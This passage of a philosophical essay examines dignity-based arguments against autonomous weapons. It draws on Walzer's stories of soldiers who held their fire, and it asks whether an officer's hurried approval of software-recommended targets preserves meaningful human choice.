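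Perišić replies that if dignity is intrinsic to every human being, soldiers have it too. This seems right, and many conscripts could not opt out anyway. She adds that soldiers facing machines are weaker and more vulnerable. But so is a soldier with a rifle facing a bomber, and vulnerability alone does not show that anyone has treated him as an object.

This argument leaves it unclear what a person would have to do to satisfy it. Heyns says the problem does not arise where human control is meaningful. Yet an officer who approves a strike after seeing only a name and a score is also looking at data. Presumably the officer would have to know something about the target as an individual and take it into account, which is more than many ordinary attacks involve.

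### Machines have no compassion

1. The law of war permits soldiers to kill some people whom compassion would lead them to spare.
2. A machine cannot feel compassion.
3. An army that replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons therefore removes a protection, and with it the target's hope of mercy.
4. To remove that hope is to deny the target's humanity, and so to violate dignity.

Heyns sees two barriers to killing in war. An attack has to be lawful, and a human being has to think it warranted. He argues that autonomous weapons remove the second barrier. He mentions Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified Stigler for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it. Heyns accepts that most people under attack have no real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity,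 but he thinks it matters that the possibility exists. He believes the world would be bleaker for everyone if it disappeared altogether, so he regards humanity's dignity as at stake along with the target's.

This argument requires the attacker to be a person who can recognise the target as a fellow human being, be moved by that, and still be able to hold fire. A pilot who watches a man on a screen for an hour might meet this requirement, even from a thousand kilometres away.

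Human emotions also make war crueller. Heller, quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, insists that anyone who cites compassion as an argument against more discriminating weapons must also consider the soldiers who feel none and deliberately kill civilians. Heyns provides some evidence for this view. He calls human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and notes that a robot, which has no fear of death, could wait to be fired on before firing back.

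If the argument is about saving lives, it depends on whether compassion prevents more deaths than fear, anger and revenge cause. This would be extremely difficult to measure, because a soldier who decides not to shoot rarely leaves a record of it. If the argument is about dignity, the number of deaths matters less, but so does compassion, since a target spared out of principle, or on an impulse the soldier can't explain, receives the same mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky argue from dignity and base their case on the freedom to hold fire.

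The dispute over Heller's article continued in a 2025 symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The symposium included Schwarz and Renic's commentary *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* and closed with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Judging by their titles, the two sides still seem far apart.

### Whether a weapon could respect dignity

Kahn argues that, to respect human dignity, an autonomous weapon must act as a responsible combatant would. The attack must be militarily necessary, and the weapon must distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and minimise incidental harm to them.

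He supports this with a series of cases. An officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position, and the only soldiers available will, she believes, attack civilians. She also has advanced autonomous weapons that very probably would not. Kahn thinks she may use the weapons. If capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians, he thinks she must use them. In a third case, her soldiers are better and would probably obey the law, but the weapons are even more accurate. Kahn concludes that here too she must use the weapons, unless other considerations count against it.

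He grants, for the sake of argument, that using machines expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers they kill. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from non-basic dignity, which bigotry may violate. He thinks this contempt violates non-basic dignity, and he gives almost absolute priority to protecting civilians' basic dignity.

Kahn's argument depends heavily on the ranking, which he admits he asserts "rather dogmatically". His test is also so close to the existing rules of attack that a lawful killing by a machine could hardly fail it. Someone who believes a lawful killing can still wrong its victim will think Kahn has assumed the answer.

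Still, Kahn's cases raise the question of how many civilian deaths a dignified death for soldiers is worth. Heyns answers that human rights law forbids torture and mass surveillance even where they would save lives. But nobody is entitled to torture another person, whereas enemy soldiers are already liable to lawful attack. If using a machine only adds contempt to their deaths, it is hard to see why many civilians should die to avoid it. Kahn's cases were about the future, since in July 2022 he thought there were few if any contexts in which autonomous weapons could be expected to consistently outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

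### Artillery, cruise missiles and landmines

People have long killed enemies without seeing their faces. If the arguments from dignity condemn all such killing, they are not specifically objections to autonomous weapons. The table shows how the arguments apply to three older weapons, assuming people choose the targets of the artillery and the missile in the usual way.

| What dignity requires | Artillery | Cruise missile | Landmine |
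|---|---|---|---|
| A decision by someone who understands the worth of a life | Met | Met | Not met for the particular victim |
| Deliberation about the attack | Met if someone has considered the target | Met for the building, less clearly for the people inside | Not met for the particular victim |
| Not treating the target as an object | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not met |
| A chance of compassion | Slight, unless an observer can see the target | Slight | None once the mine is laid |

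When a gun crew fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away, the people under the shells are at least as anonymous to the crew as a vehicle's occupants are to the commander of the loitering drone. Anyone who objects to the drone because it reduces people to data or leaves no room for pity seems bound to object to much artillery fire as well. Heyns also argues that a soldier who risks his own life shows some respect for the life he takes. But the crew of a ship that launches a cruise missile may run almost no risk, and Heller rejects the demand for psychological suffering and sacrifice.

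The cruise missile also shows that delay alone is not the problem. A missile flying at about 900 kilometres an hour takes about an hour to reach a building 900 kilometres away, twice as long as the loitering drone searches, and someone may walk into the building before it arrives. But the missile's planners chose that building, whereas the drone's commander chose only a class of vehicle and an area. Asaro's requirement of deliberation fits this difference fairly well, because it allows most artillery and missile strikes but gives a reason to object to the drone.

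Landmines fail every test these arguments set, and a defender of the arguments can consistently reply that mines violate dignity too. But according to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign against anti-personnel mines succeeded by presenting them as indiscriminate weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike, not by appealing to dignity. The defender's reply also covers anti-vehicle mines, which are still lawful, so anyone who makes it is calling for a much wider change in the law of war than a ban on new technology.

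Amanda Sharkey concludes from such comparisons that autonomous weapons do violate dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that the case against autonomous weapons should not rest on dignity alone. She also worries that the concept is vague. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its work on weapons, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". Sharkey points out that this promise might rule out all military research or only some of it. She relies more on the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.

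Rosert and Sauer answer that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and the law of war depends on them. This is a fair reply to the complaint that dignity is vague, although lawyers have had decades to work out how those terms apply to attacks. Unlike the arguments from deliberation and from treating people as objects, Sharkey's preferred argument relies on a prediction that machines will not acquire the understanding they lack.

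### How much human involvement would be enough

Suppose that the approving officer has ten seconds for each target and sees only a name and a score. He makes the decision and understands what a human life is worth, so he answers the objection that a machine cannot understand this. He almost certainly does not satisfy Asaro, because he has not seen the underlying evidence and would not have time to weigh it. He might satisfy Asaro if he had an hour and the underlying images.

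Heyns would accept a smaller human role in some cases. He thinks people might keep meaningful control if they program a weapon and have a real power to override it, with enough time to use that power. Perišić holds that a person should always be able to approve or reject a targeting decision, even if a machine selected the target. The officer formally has that power, but Perišić warns that speed and automation bias can make such oversight meaningless.

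Giving the officer more time would not satisfy someone who objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data, because he could study a score for an hour and still know nothing about the person behind it. Compassion also requires that he learn something that could move him, such as that the target is carrying a child or trying to help a wounded friend. Whether a weak choice can answer the concern about dignity therefore depends on which argument one accepts. The officer's ten seconds are enough if dignity requires only a decision by someone who understands what a life is worth, but far from enough if it requires deliberation, regard for the target as an individual or a real chance of compassion.

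## The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument from dignity on a person's freedom to decline a killing that the law allows, for any reason or for none. This is a simpler basis than deliberation or compassion. Their main examples are the stories of "naked soldiers" that Walzer collected from soldiers' letters and memoirs in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

### Soldiers who held their fire

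George Orwell tells the best-known story of a soldier choosing not to fire. He was sniping during the Spanish Civil War when a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along its top, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers seemed to him "visibly a fellow-creature".

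Walzer retells four similar stories from the two world wars:

- In 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen and his unit saw a lone German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out like a diver's. Nobody offered to shoot, because he looked too funny, and they soon took him prisoner.
- Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath some 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him.
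- At Anzio in Italy, Raleigh Trevelyan watched a German wander across his line of fire, apparently enjoying the sunrise. Trevelyan told his men just to scare him away.
- Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found that he wanted a cigarette too, and could not fire. He asked his corporal whether he would do it, and the corporal also refused.

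Walzer does not think killing these men would have been wrong. Soldiers belong to a class of people who are armed and trained to fight, so their enemies may attack them at any time, even in the bath. He sees the refusals as acts of kindness and compares them to supererogation, the philosophers' term for doing more than duty requires, although the soldiers who held their fire did less than they were permitted to do.

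The stories also show that a soldier who spares an enemy may not save him and may endanger his own comrades. Graves's scruple did not save the bather, because the next man with the rifle did not share it. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that they should have killed the German, who would now tell his friends where their trenches were.

### The ability to do otherwise

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus based an argument against autonomous weapons on this freedom. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), he contends that such a weapon executes a targeting decision its human programmers have already made. He can therefore agree with critics who say that the programmers' decision to kill is as human as a rifleman's. But he thinks the chance to go back on that decision is lost. A soldier with his finger on the trigger can still pity the man in his sights and decide not to fire,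 whereas the weapon will carry out its programming.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a programmer called Tam, who instructs a weapon to attack enemy combatants. Tam has made the large choice, and the weapon makes a small one when it selects one combatant rather than the two beside him. Leveringhaus doubts that the small choice violates the dead man's dignity, since soldiers often die simply for being in the wrong place. He objects instead that no human is present when the weapon applies force, so nobody can revise Tam's decision.

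Leveringhaus argues that even if enemy combatants have no right to be spared, it can matter that nobody is able to spare them, because a killing can be permissible and still undesirable. This fits Walzer's stories well. Orwell owed the running man nothing, but it still seems good that he did not shoot.

One could also object that modern weapons took away most of this freedom long ago, since a bomber crew at 15,000 feet will never see a man holding up his trousers. Leveringhaus answers that somebody in the aircraft still has to decide whether to push the button. He concedes that a supervisor's chance of overriding a fast weapon may be extremely small. If so, he would conclude that many existing weapons are more troubling, and autonomous weapons less exceptional, than people assume.

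Leveringhaus rests his case on human agency rather than dignity, which makes the argument easier to outweigh. If sending a machine violates no duty to the enemy soldier, sending one could be justified if it saved enough lives. He accepts this, and claims only that the weapons would have to save many lives and that those who favour them have to prove they would.

### The gap below the legal limit

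Shany and Shereshevsky agree with Leveringhaus about the ability to do otherwise and connect it to the permissive structure of the law of war. Their argument from this structure has five steps:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
2. People therefore often do less harm than the law allows.
3. This restraint is part of what makes war more humane.
4. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds leaves no room for restraint.
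5. Using such weapons therefore undermines the law's humane purpose, even if they never break a rule.

In a June 2025 summary for an Oxford blog on AI ethics, Shany and Shereshevsky call the most harm that the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor", though the actual harm could always be lower. People have many reasons for doing less harm than the law allows. A soldier may feel pity, or a government may want to limit the carnage to make reconciliation easier after the war. Sometimes people hold back for no apparent reason. A machine that attacks everything it lawfully can would turn a permission into an instruction and close the gap between the ceiling and the floor.

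An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the gap. Suppose an army comes across 100 enemy soldiers, all of them lawful targets. Human soldiers attack 80 of them and spare 20. Every attack kills its target, and on average one civilian also dies for every two attacks, so 40 civilians die. A machine attacks all 100. If it is as accurate as the soldiers, it kills 50 civilians, because each additional attack also endangers bystanders.

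| Who attacks (all figures invented) | Lawful targets killed | Civilians killed | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Machine, equally accurate | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Machine with half as many civilian deaths per attack | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Machine with a tenth as many civilian deaths per attack | 100 | 5 | 105 |

A machine that halves the civilian deaths per attack still causes more deaths overall than the soldiers. To match their total, it would have to cut civilian deaths per attack by 60 per cent. The machine in the last row cuts them by much more, and Shany and Shereshevsky concede that an autonomous weapon might be justified in that kind of case.

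The result depends on which deaths one counts and how much weight each gets. If a civilian's death is twice as bad as a soldier's, the machine that halves civilian deaths per attack does better than the human soldiers, scoring 150 against their 160. Trevelyan's sergeant would add that spared enemies go on fighting. If all deaths count equally and the 20 spared soldiers later kill five people in total, the human total rises to 125, the same as the machine's.

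The third step is the most open to dispute. Shany and Shereshevsky believe that the drafters of humanitarian law were trying to promote this gap. A sceptic could answer that the drafters left tactics to the armies because no state would agree to treaty rules on when to attack. If so, restraint is a welcome effect of the law's structure but not its purpose, and an army that attacked whenever the law allowed would not be undermining that purpose. It would still be doing more harm than it needed to, and one can object to that whatever the drafters wanted.

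### An outcome that nobody can change

The structural argument is mostly about how much harm armies do. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument from dignity would apply even if a machine killed exactly as many people as the soldiers it replaced:

1. To live with dignity, people need some control over their own lives, and they need to believe that their fate is not settled in advance.
2. As long as a person can still decline to fire, the outcome of an attack is open for both the attacker and the target.
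3. Once a weapon has replaced that person entirely, neither the one who deployed it nor the one facing it can reasonably believe that the attack might end differently.
4. Using such a weapon therefore offends against the dignity of both.

They take their idea of control from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. An attacker who can say no is more than a cog in a machine, and his target has something to hope for. They therefore define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Even a careful decision to launch is not enough, because it comes too early to keep the outcome open.

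Their claim differs from the argument that machines lack compassion. They do not say that soldiers' feelings do more good than harm, so they avoid Heller's objection about soldiers who feel no compassion. A soldier who spares someone on a whim or out of confusion exercises the freedom they care about as fully as one moved by pity.

When Shany and Shereshevsky say that the outcome is fixed, they must mean only that no person can still change it, since nobody knows what it will be. Leveringhaus points out that autonomous weapons are hard to predict because nobody can say in advance where or when one will strike, or which tank it will hit. The commander of the loitering drone does not know whether it will find a vehicle at all. A crew might drive out of the search area, or the drone might miss.

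The claim that the target has nothing to hope for is also too strong, because a weapon assumed to obey the law of war completely would have to hold its fire against anyone who surrenders. The target's real loss is the chance of being spared while he is still a lawful target, as Orwell's man and the Austrian with the cigarette were.

Raz's idea of authorship also fits the attacker much better than the target. A soldier who decides not to shoot shapes his own life and the target's, but the target shapes neither, because his survival depends on the soldier's mood. A predictable machine might even give the target more control. If he knows that it attacks only armoured vehicles, he can get out and walk away, whereas nothing he does will reliably persuade a sniper to spare him. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that people who deal with one another can at least try to influence each other, for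 instance by pleading. But a target can hardly plead with a sniper 700 yards away or with the operator of a drone overhead.

### Weapons set below the legal limit

An army does not have to program a weapon to attack every lawful target. Armies already give soldiers rules of engagement, which are orders on when to use force and can be much stricter than the law. They could do the same for machines. The commander of the loitering drone might set it to attack only vehicles moving towards her own lines, although the law would also let her attack retreating ones.

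Suppose the army in the invented example uses the machine that halves civilian deaths per attack, but limits it to 80 attacks. The machine then kills 80 soldiers and 20 civilians. The total of 100 deaths is lower than any in the table, and the gap below the legal limit is as wide as when people did the fighting.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not discuss limits of this kind. Their structural argument is about a weapon that attacks every lawful target it can identify, and they give no reason why every autonomous weapon must do so. They also have a practical worry about escalation, since software can find far more targets than people can, and an army with a long list of lawful targets may be tempted to attack them all. That is a good reason to insist on strict limits, but it does not rule out a weapon that has them.

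They could reply that limits set in advance spare people by category, never as individuals. The drone would ignore every retreating vehicle and attack every advancing one, including one whose driver had stopped to help a wounded enemy. This is true, but it changes the objection from one about the amount of harm to one about the absence of a person who could respond to the particular case. Only the argument from dignity still has much force against a weapon with sensible limits.

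### Whose freedom it is

The law of war lets the warring parties decide whether to attack, but individual soldiers do not necessarily have the same freedom. Orwell observed in *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943) that all armies enforce orders, by punishment if necessary. A soldier who refuses an order to attack a lawful target may face a court martial, and arguing that humanitarian law did not require the attack will probably not help him.

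Walzer's stories support this. Trevelyan was in a position to decide for his men. Lussu knew it was his duty to fire, and Walzer remarks that even to the soldiers, refusing seemed to go against military duty. No one in the five stories disobeyed a direct order to shoot. The soldiers had been left to decide for themselves, which is different from having a right to refuse.

Shany and Shereshevsky write that the choice belongs to the soldier "and others in the chain of command", but their two arguments depend on different people in that chain. Anyone in the army who holds back can keep actual harm below the legal limit, whether a general who cancels a strike, a commander who restricts a weapon before launch, or a sniper who lowers his rifle. The argument from dignity requires someone who can still decline to fire during the engagement, and that person often has the least authority to do so.

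They do not discuss punishment for refusing a lawful order. On pressure in general, they answer that only the formal ability to choose matters. Courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under great social and psychological pressure, so the law evidently treats them as able to choose. Leveringhaus goes further and sees refusing an order as what distinguishes human agency from a machine's.

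This answer is reasonable, because a soldier who would be punished for refusing can still refuse, but the comparison with criminal responsibility is imperfect. The law requires a soldier to disobey an order to massacre prisoners, whereas his own country's law may require him to obey an order to shoot a bathing enemy. The freedom in the argument from dignity is then little more than a physical ability to disobey and accept the consequences. A machine lacks even that ability, but the ability is weaker than the word "freedom" suggests and has no basis in the permissive rules of humanitarian law.

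### Cruelty, favouritism and whim

A person who is free to spare some enemies is also free to choose which ones. A soldier might spare those who look like him and shoot the rest, and every shot would be lawful. Walzer suspects a similar partiality in Graves, whose reluctance to shoot the man in the bath may have had more to do with how an officer and a gentleman ought to behave than with concern for the man. Walzer hesitates to call it a moral feeling, and he certainly doesn't see it as one "conceived to extend across class lines".

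This kind of unfairness does not push the harm above what the law allows, because each enemy a soldier spares, however arbitrarily, is one fewer death than the law permits. Cruelty beyond the law is more serious, because a person who can decline to fire at a lawful target can also fire at an unlawful one. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves mention anger, hate and vengeance among the possible reasons for the very high number of civilian deaths in Gaza.

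They set the matter aside by assuming that a machine might follow the law better than people do, and argue that the loss of choice would still be a reason against using it. This works for lawful targets, for whom human choice can only improve on what such a machine would do. It works less well for civilians. A bystander gains if someone calls off a lawful attack that would have killed her too, but human choice also endangers her, because a person might aim at her and a machine that always obeyed the law would not.

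The same difficulty affects their claim that war should not become fully scripted. Where the script forbids killing someone, it would be better if soldiers followed it. So leaving the outcome open seems valuable only insofar as it lets soldiers be more merciful than the script. But human discretion also lets them kill people the script protects, so the argument from dignity has to be weighed against the danger to those people.

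### A machine built to spare

Engineers might build a weapon that obeys the law and sometimes holds its fire when the law would let it attack. Shany and Shereshevsky raise this possibility as one of two caveats to their argument. They accept that it would weaken their case, especially the part based on permissive rules, because the machine would show more restraint than the law requires, as people do.

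They are less sure what it would do to the argument from dignity, since the machine's acts of mercy would also follow a program. They also doubt that it will happen, because they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and because a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate human fear, revenge and hatred. The doubt about imitation is less convincing than it looks, because a machine could spare people without copying human behaviour. A rule against attacking anyone who is unarmed and undressed would be enough to save the man in the bath.

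Rules of that kind were tried in the nineteenth century. Walzer describes an attempt to protect lone sentries, and quotes an English writer on war who thought that shooting one from a distance could only be called murder. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them in. Walzer says such arrangements never lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side eventually refuses to follow them.

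Another weakness of programmed mercy is that an enemy can exploit any exemption he can predict. If soldiers learned that a drone never attacks men who are holding up their trousers, many would start holding up their trousers, and an army that noticed this would soon remove the exemption. Nobody can plan around Orwell's reluctance to shoot. This unpredictability is a practical advantage of human discretion that Shany and Shereshevsky do not mention.

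Suppose a machine were made unpredictable by using a random number generator to spare one lawful target in five. It would spare targets as often, on average, as the human soldiers in the invented example. The outcome of each attack would be uncertain until the last moment, and the target could reasonably hope to be spared. Yet this seems very unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks autonomous weapons violate dignity.

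If the lottery is not good enough, an open outcome cannot be what matters most. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably reply that a person has to make the decision. But they also hold that the decision may be a mere whim, and the target has little reason to prefer a stranger's whim to a roll of the dice. Walzer's explanation of the stories is easier to accept. The soldiers held their fire because they suddenly saw a fellow human being, which a random number generator cannot do. But that explanation relies on the compassion, or at least the recognition, that Shany and Shereshevsky tried to do without, so Heller's objection would apply again.

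### A target who does not know who decides

None of the men whom Walzer's soldiers spared seems to have known that someone was deciding whether to shoot him. Lussu hesitated precisely because the Austrian was so unaware of the danger. These men did not hope for mercy, so the stories are good evidence of what the choice means to the attacker but no evidence of what it means to the target.

Even a soldier who knows he is under attack may not know whether the drone attacking him has a pilot, because piloted and autonomous drones can look the same from the ground. Dignity is unlikely to depend on what the target believes, since that would have two implausible consequences. An army could protect the enemy's dignity by letting them think that every drone has a pilot, and it would violate the dignity of a man who mistook a piloted drone for an autonomous one.

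Shany and Shereshevsky do not discuss a target who does not know who decides. But they give some weight to belief itself, since they say a dignified life includes the perception that nobody's life story is written in advance. They cite the philosopher Saul Smilansky's view that people need to believe in free will whether or not it exists.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to stop relying on the target's hope and say that it matters whether somebody could in fact have spared him, even if he never knew. The other is to apply the argument to a general practice instead of a single attack. If all armies kept people in charge of every engagement, and soldiers knew this, anyone under fire could reasonably hope that a person on the other side might relent. The second repair keeps more of what Shany and Shereshevsky say about hope. But it supports an international rule better than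 it supports a complaint about one strike, and the hope would fade if even a few armies secretly broke the rule.

### Why they do not call for a ban

Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that other considerations could override the case for human choice, especially if machines dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced the suffering in war, so they do not defend an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. They see humanitarian law as a pragmatic body of rules whose main aim is to limit suffering, and it would be strange for them to reject a weapon that limited it far better than soldiers can.

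This puts Shany and Shereshevsky close to Leveringhaus, who also wants a stricter standard for using these weapons. But he does not base his argument on dignity, and he points out that duty-based moral theories would not allow dignity to be sacrificed to save lives. Shany and Shereshevsky do appeal to dignity, yet they accept this sacrifice. To support their position, they cite threshold deontology, the view that a moral duty holds until breaking it would prevent a sufficiently large amount of harm.

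They suggest that a state could make its case in the legal review of new weapons under Additional Protocol I. It would have to show that the weapon is likely to improve compliance with the law enough to make up for removing people from the last step of an attack. One concern is that the state that wants the weapon would normally carry out this review itself.

The review would also need some idea of how much weight to give the loss of human choice, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not say where the threshold lies. In the invented example, the most accurate machine causes 105 deaths where human soldiers cause 120. Two governments could accept their whole argument and still disagree about whether saving 15 lives is enough to justify the machine.

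## Constrained choice and the standard it falls short of

Shany and Shereshevsky leave open how much suffering a machine must prevent before it may replace a human choice, but they are more definite about how little choice a person needs. Discussing decision-support systems at the end of their June 2025 Oxford post, they suggest that a constrained choice "could suffice" to answer their concern about dignity, although it might not meet the "emerging" standard of meaningful human control.

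Constrained choices "might" fall short of the standard and "could" suffice, but only for the authors' own concern about dignity. The claim does not address the view that dignity requires deliberation or regard for the target as an individual. Still, if it is right, an army can meet the authors' objection from dignity by keeping the approving officer, however hurried he is, but not by replacing him with a more accurate machine.

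### Five ways to narrow a choice

Shany and Shereshevsky do not define a constrained choice. In the situations they discuss, at least five things can narrow one:

- **Time.** The officer may have an hour for each target or 20 seconds.
- **Information.** He may see live video of the target or only a name and a score.
- **Volume.** At 20 seconds each, he would decide 180 cases an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. At ten minutes each, he would decide 48.
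- **Orders and pressure.** His superiors may expect a certain number of strikes a day, or make him explain every rejection in writing.
- **Framing by a machine.** The software determines whom he considers at all, in what order and with what label attached.

Only a lack of time can clearly remove the choice, because nobody can stop an attack that is over before they can react. The other four make refusal less likely but leave it possible. An officer can still refuse when he knows nothing about the target or when his superiors will be angry with him.

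Framing also includes what happens if the officer does nothing. If he must approve each strike, the target survives whenever he hesitates, gets confused or leaves the room, but if he can only veto strikes, the strike goes ahead in those cases. Shany and Shereshevsky treat the two arrangements alike, since they count a person either in or on the loop as having control. But their post includes confusion among the things that might lead someone to spare a life, and confusion reliably does that only when a strike needs approval.

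Many of these constraints are older than computers. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that commanders may also rely too heavily on intelligence officers, and that a soldier at the front may fire at coordinates sent by a distant command centre. If those commanders and soldiers have enough choice to satisfy dignity, it would be odd to say that the approving officer lacks it merely because his information comes from software.

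### Deferring to a machine as a choice

Critics of decision-support systems worry that officers will simply accept what the software recommends. Shany and Shereshevsky say that how far officers defer is an open empirical question, but assume for the sake of argument that they defer a great deal. They give two reasons why their claim would still hold.

The first depends on why people defer, which is presumably that they believe the software is better than they are at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. But the freedom that matters to Shany and Shereshevsky is the freedom to spare a lawful target. Orwell had no doubt that he was allowed to shoot the man with the trousers. An officer can likewise accept the software's assessment of whether he may attack and still decide for himself whether he will. If he approves the strike, he has chosen to rely on the software, just as a patient who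 follows her surgeon's advice has still agreed to the operation.

The comparison with the patient also shows a weakness in the argument, because her agreement counts only if the surgeon has told her what the operation involves. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves describe a tool that gives a commander the location of a weapons cache in a residential building and indicates with certainty that no civilians are there. He is unlikely to question this during heavy fighting. He can still call off the strike, but if the tool is wrong, he does not know that there are residents to spare.

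The officer also has to notice that he is deciding both whether the strike is legal and whether carrying it out is wise or decent. A screen that shows a recommended target with "approve" and "reject" buttons does not separate these decisions. If the software ranks targets by military value, it has already suggested whom to attack first as well as whom he may attack. He could easily work a whole shift believing that his only task was to catch the machine's mistakes.

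A more basic difficulty is that the commander who launches the loitering drone has also chosen to rely on a machine, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not think her choice is enough. They can answer that the officer can stop relying on the machine at the next target, whereas the commander cannot. This difference is real, but it is a difference in the ability to refuse, so the first reason cannot support their claim without the second.

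### The formal ability to refuse

The second reason is that "the formal ability to choose" matters, rather than how free the choice is from outside pressure. Shany and Shereshevsky support this by comparison with criminal law, which holds soldiers responsible for crimes they commit under severe social and psychological pressure. They extend the argument to automation bias. A soldier may feel compelled to accept a recommendation, but he can still override it, and the person he is targeting still has some hope of being spared.

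They do not spell out what this formal ability consists of. It cannot include the power to stop a bullet in flight, or no weapon would pass. At a minimum, it seems to require three things:

1. Somebody knows that an attack on a particular target is about to take place.
2. That person can prevent it, either by acting or by doing nothing.
3. There is enough time to do so before the attack becomes impossible to stop.

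These conditions could be called the choice test. A cruise missile aimed at a particular building passes, because someone could have refused to launch it at that building. The loitering drone fails the first condition, because its commander never learns which vehicle it is about to hit. The test does not require the person to have good information, to think carefully or to have ever refused.

### Which standard a constrained choice falls short of

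The blog post says that constrained choices might fall short of meaningful human control, which is hard to reconcile with the article's narrow definition of it. That definition requires only that someone can intervene during the engagement, so the approving officer meets it even if he has only 20 seconds.

Shany and Shereshevsky probably mean different things by "meaningful human control" in the article and the post. The article uses a working definition chosen to isolate the question of real-time human involvement. The post seems to refer to the stricter standards that others have proposed, most of which also require adequate information. If so, the two publications are consistent, and Shany and Shereshevsky are claiming that dignity requires less than those standards do.

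The ambiguity could still let a government that wanted to approve strikes in 20 seconds cite the article's definition and claim that all its attacks were under meaningful human control. Shany and Shereshevsky would not have endorsed this claim, since their article concludes only that decision-support tools leave room for "some degree of human agency and choice".

The "emerging" standard is also now uncertain. The Geneva text of September 2026 is not binding, leaves out decision-support systems and does not use the word "meaningful". The officer therefore falls short mainly of definitions proposed by researchers and campaigners, and of what many states say they want.

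### A power that nobody uses

A British monarch can legally refuse assent to a bill Parliament has passed, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and few people would say the monarch has meaningful control over legislation. An officer who approves 1,440 targets in a shift and rejects none may similarly lack meaningful control over targeting, despite having the power to refuse.

One reply is that people do not lose an ability by not using it. A sniper who has never spared anyone could spare the next man he sees. But it seems to matter why the officer approves everything. He may have looked at each case and thought the strike was worth carrying out, or he may have stopped reading the screen hours ago. If a photograph of the target holding a baby had appeared, the attentive officer might have refused, while the inattentive one would have approved that strike too.

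A defender of constrained choice could therefore add a requirement that the officer would refuse if he saw a reason to. But this would bring back the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which makes control depend on responsiveness to reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky deliberately avoid this requirement, because they count a choice made on a whim as fully as one made for a reason. To be consistent, they would have to say that the inattentive officer also meets their standard, since he could look up at any moment. This position is coherent, but it makes the target's dignity depend on an ability the officer has forgotten he has.

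Counting how often officers reject recommendations would not help much either. An officer who rejects one in ten because the software has misidentified somebody is checking its accuracy. That is valuable, but the freedom at issue is the freedom to reject a recommendation that is correct. An army could have a high rejection rate without its officers ever showing mercy, and an officer who rejects almost nothing may once have let a correctly identified man go because he was carrying his shopping.

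### Duress, orders and mistakes

Criminal law also recognises that some choices are too constrained to deserve full blame. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the article on superior orders in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which allows a soldier accused of a war crime to plead that he was following orders. The plea succeeds only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute has a separate defence of duress for someone who acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid a threat of imminent death or serious injury, without intending to cause a greater harm.

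Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995. He said that when he objected, his superiors told him he could line up with the victims. In 1997 the appeals judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress could not fully excuse a soldier who killed innocent people. But when the tribunal resentenced him the following year, it took the threat into account and gave him five years in prison instead of the original ten.

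His case supports Shany and Shereshevsky in one respect, because the judges treated even a man threatened with death as having had a choice. But they also thought the threat made him less culpable. If dignity works similarly, a constrained choice could count, but for less than a free one. A hurried approval might then answer only part of the concern about dignity, so "could suffice" would be too simple.

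They could reply that they only need a threshold, and that the approving officer is well above it. His superiors may shout at him, but nobody is threatening to kill him. This seems right as far as pressure is concerned.

The comparison with criminal law works fairly well for an officer under orders, but poorly for the constraints peculiar to software, where the officer lacks information or a machine has misled him. The law is much readier to hold people responsible for what they do under pressure than for what they do in ignorance. Suppose the officer approves a strike on a house because the system has wrongly labelled the father of a family as an enemy commander. The officer has probably committed no war crime, since he neither intended to attack civilians nor knew that he was doing so. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about gaps in responsibility because international criminal law generally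 requires intent or knowledge.

### A person to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system he barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

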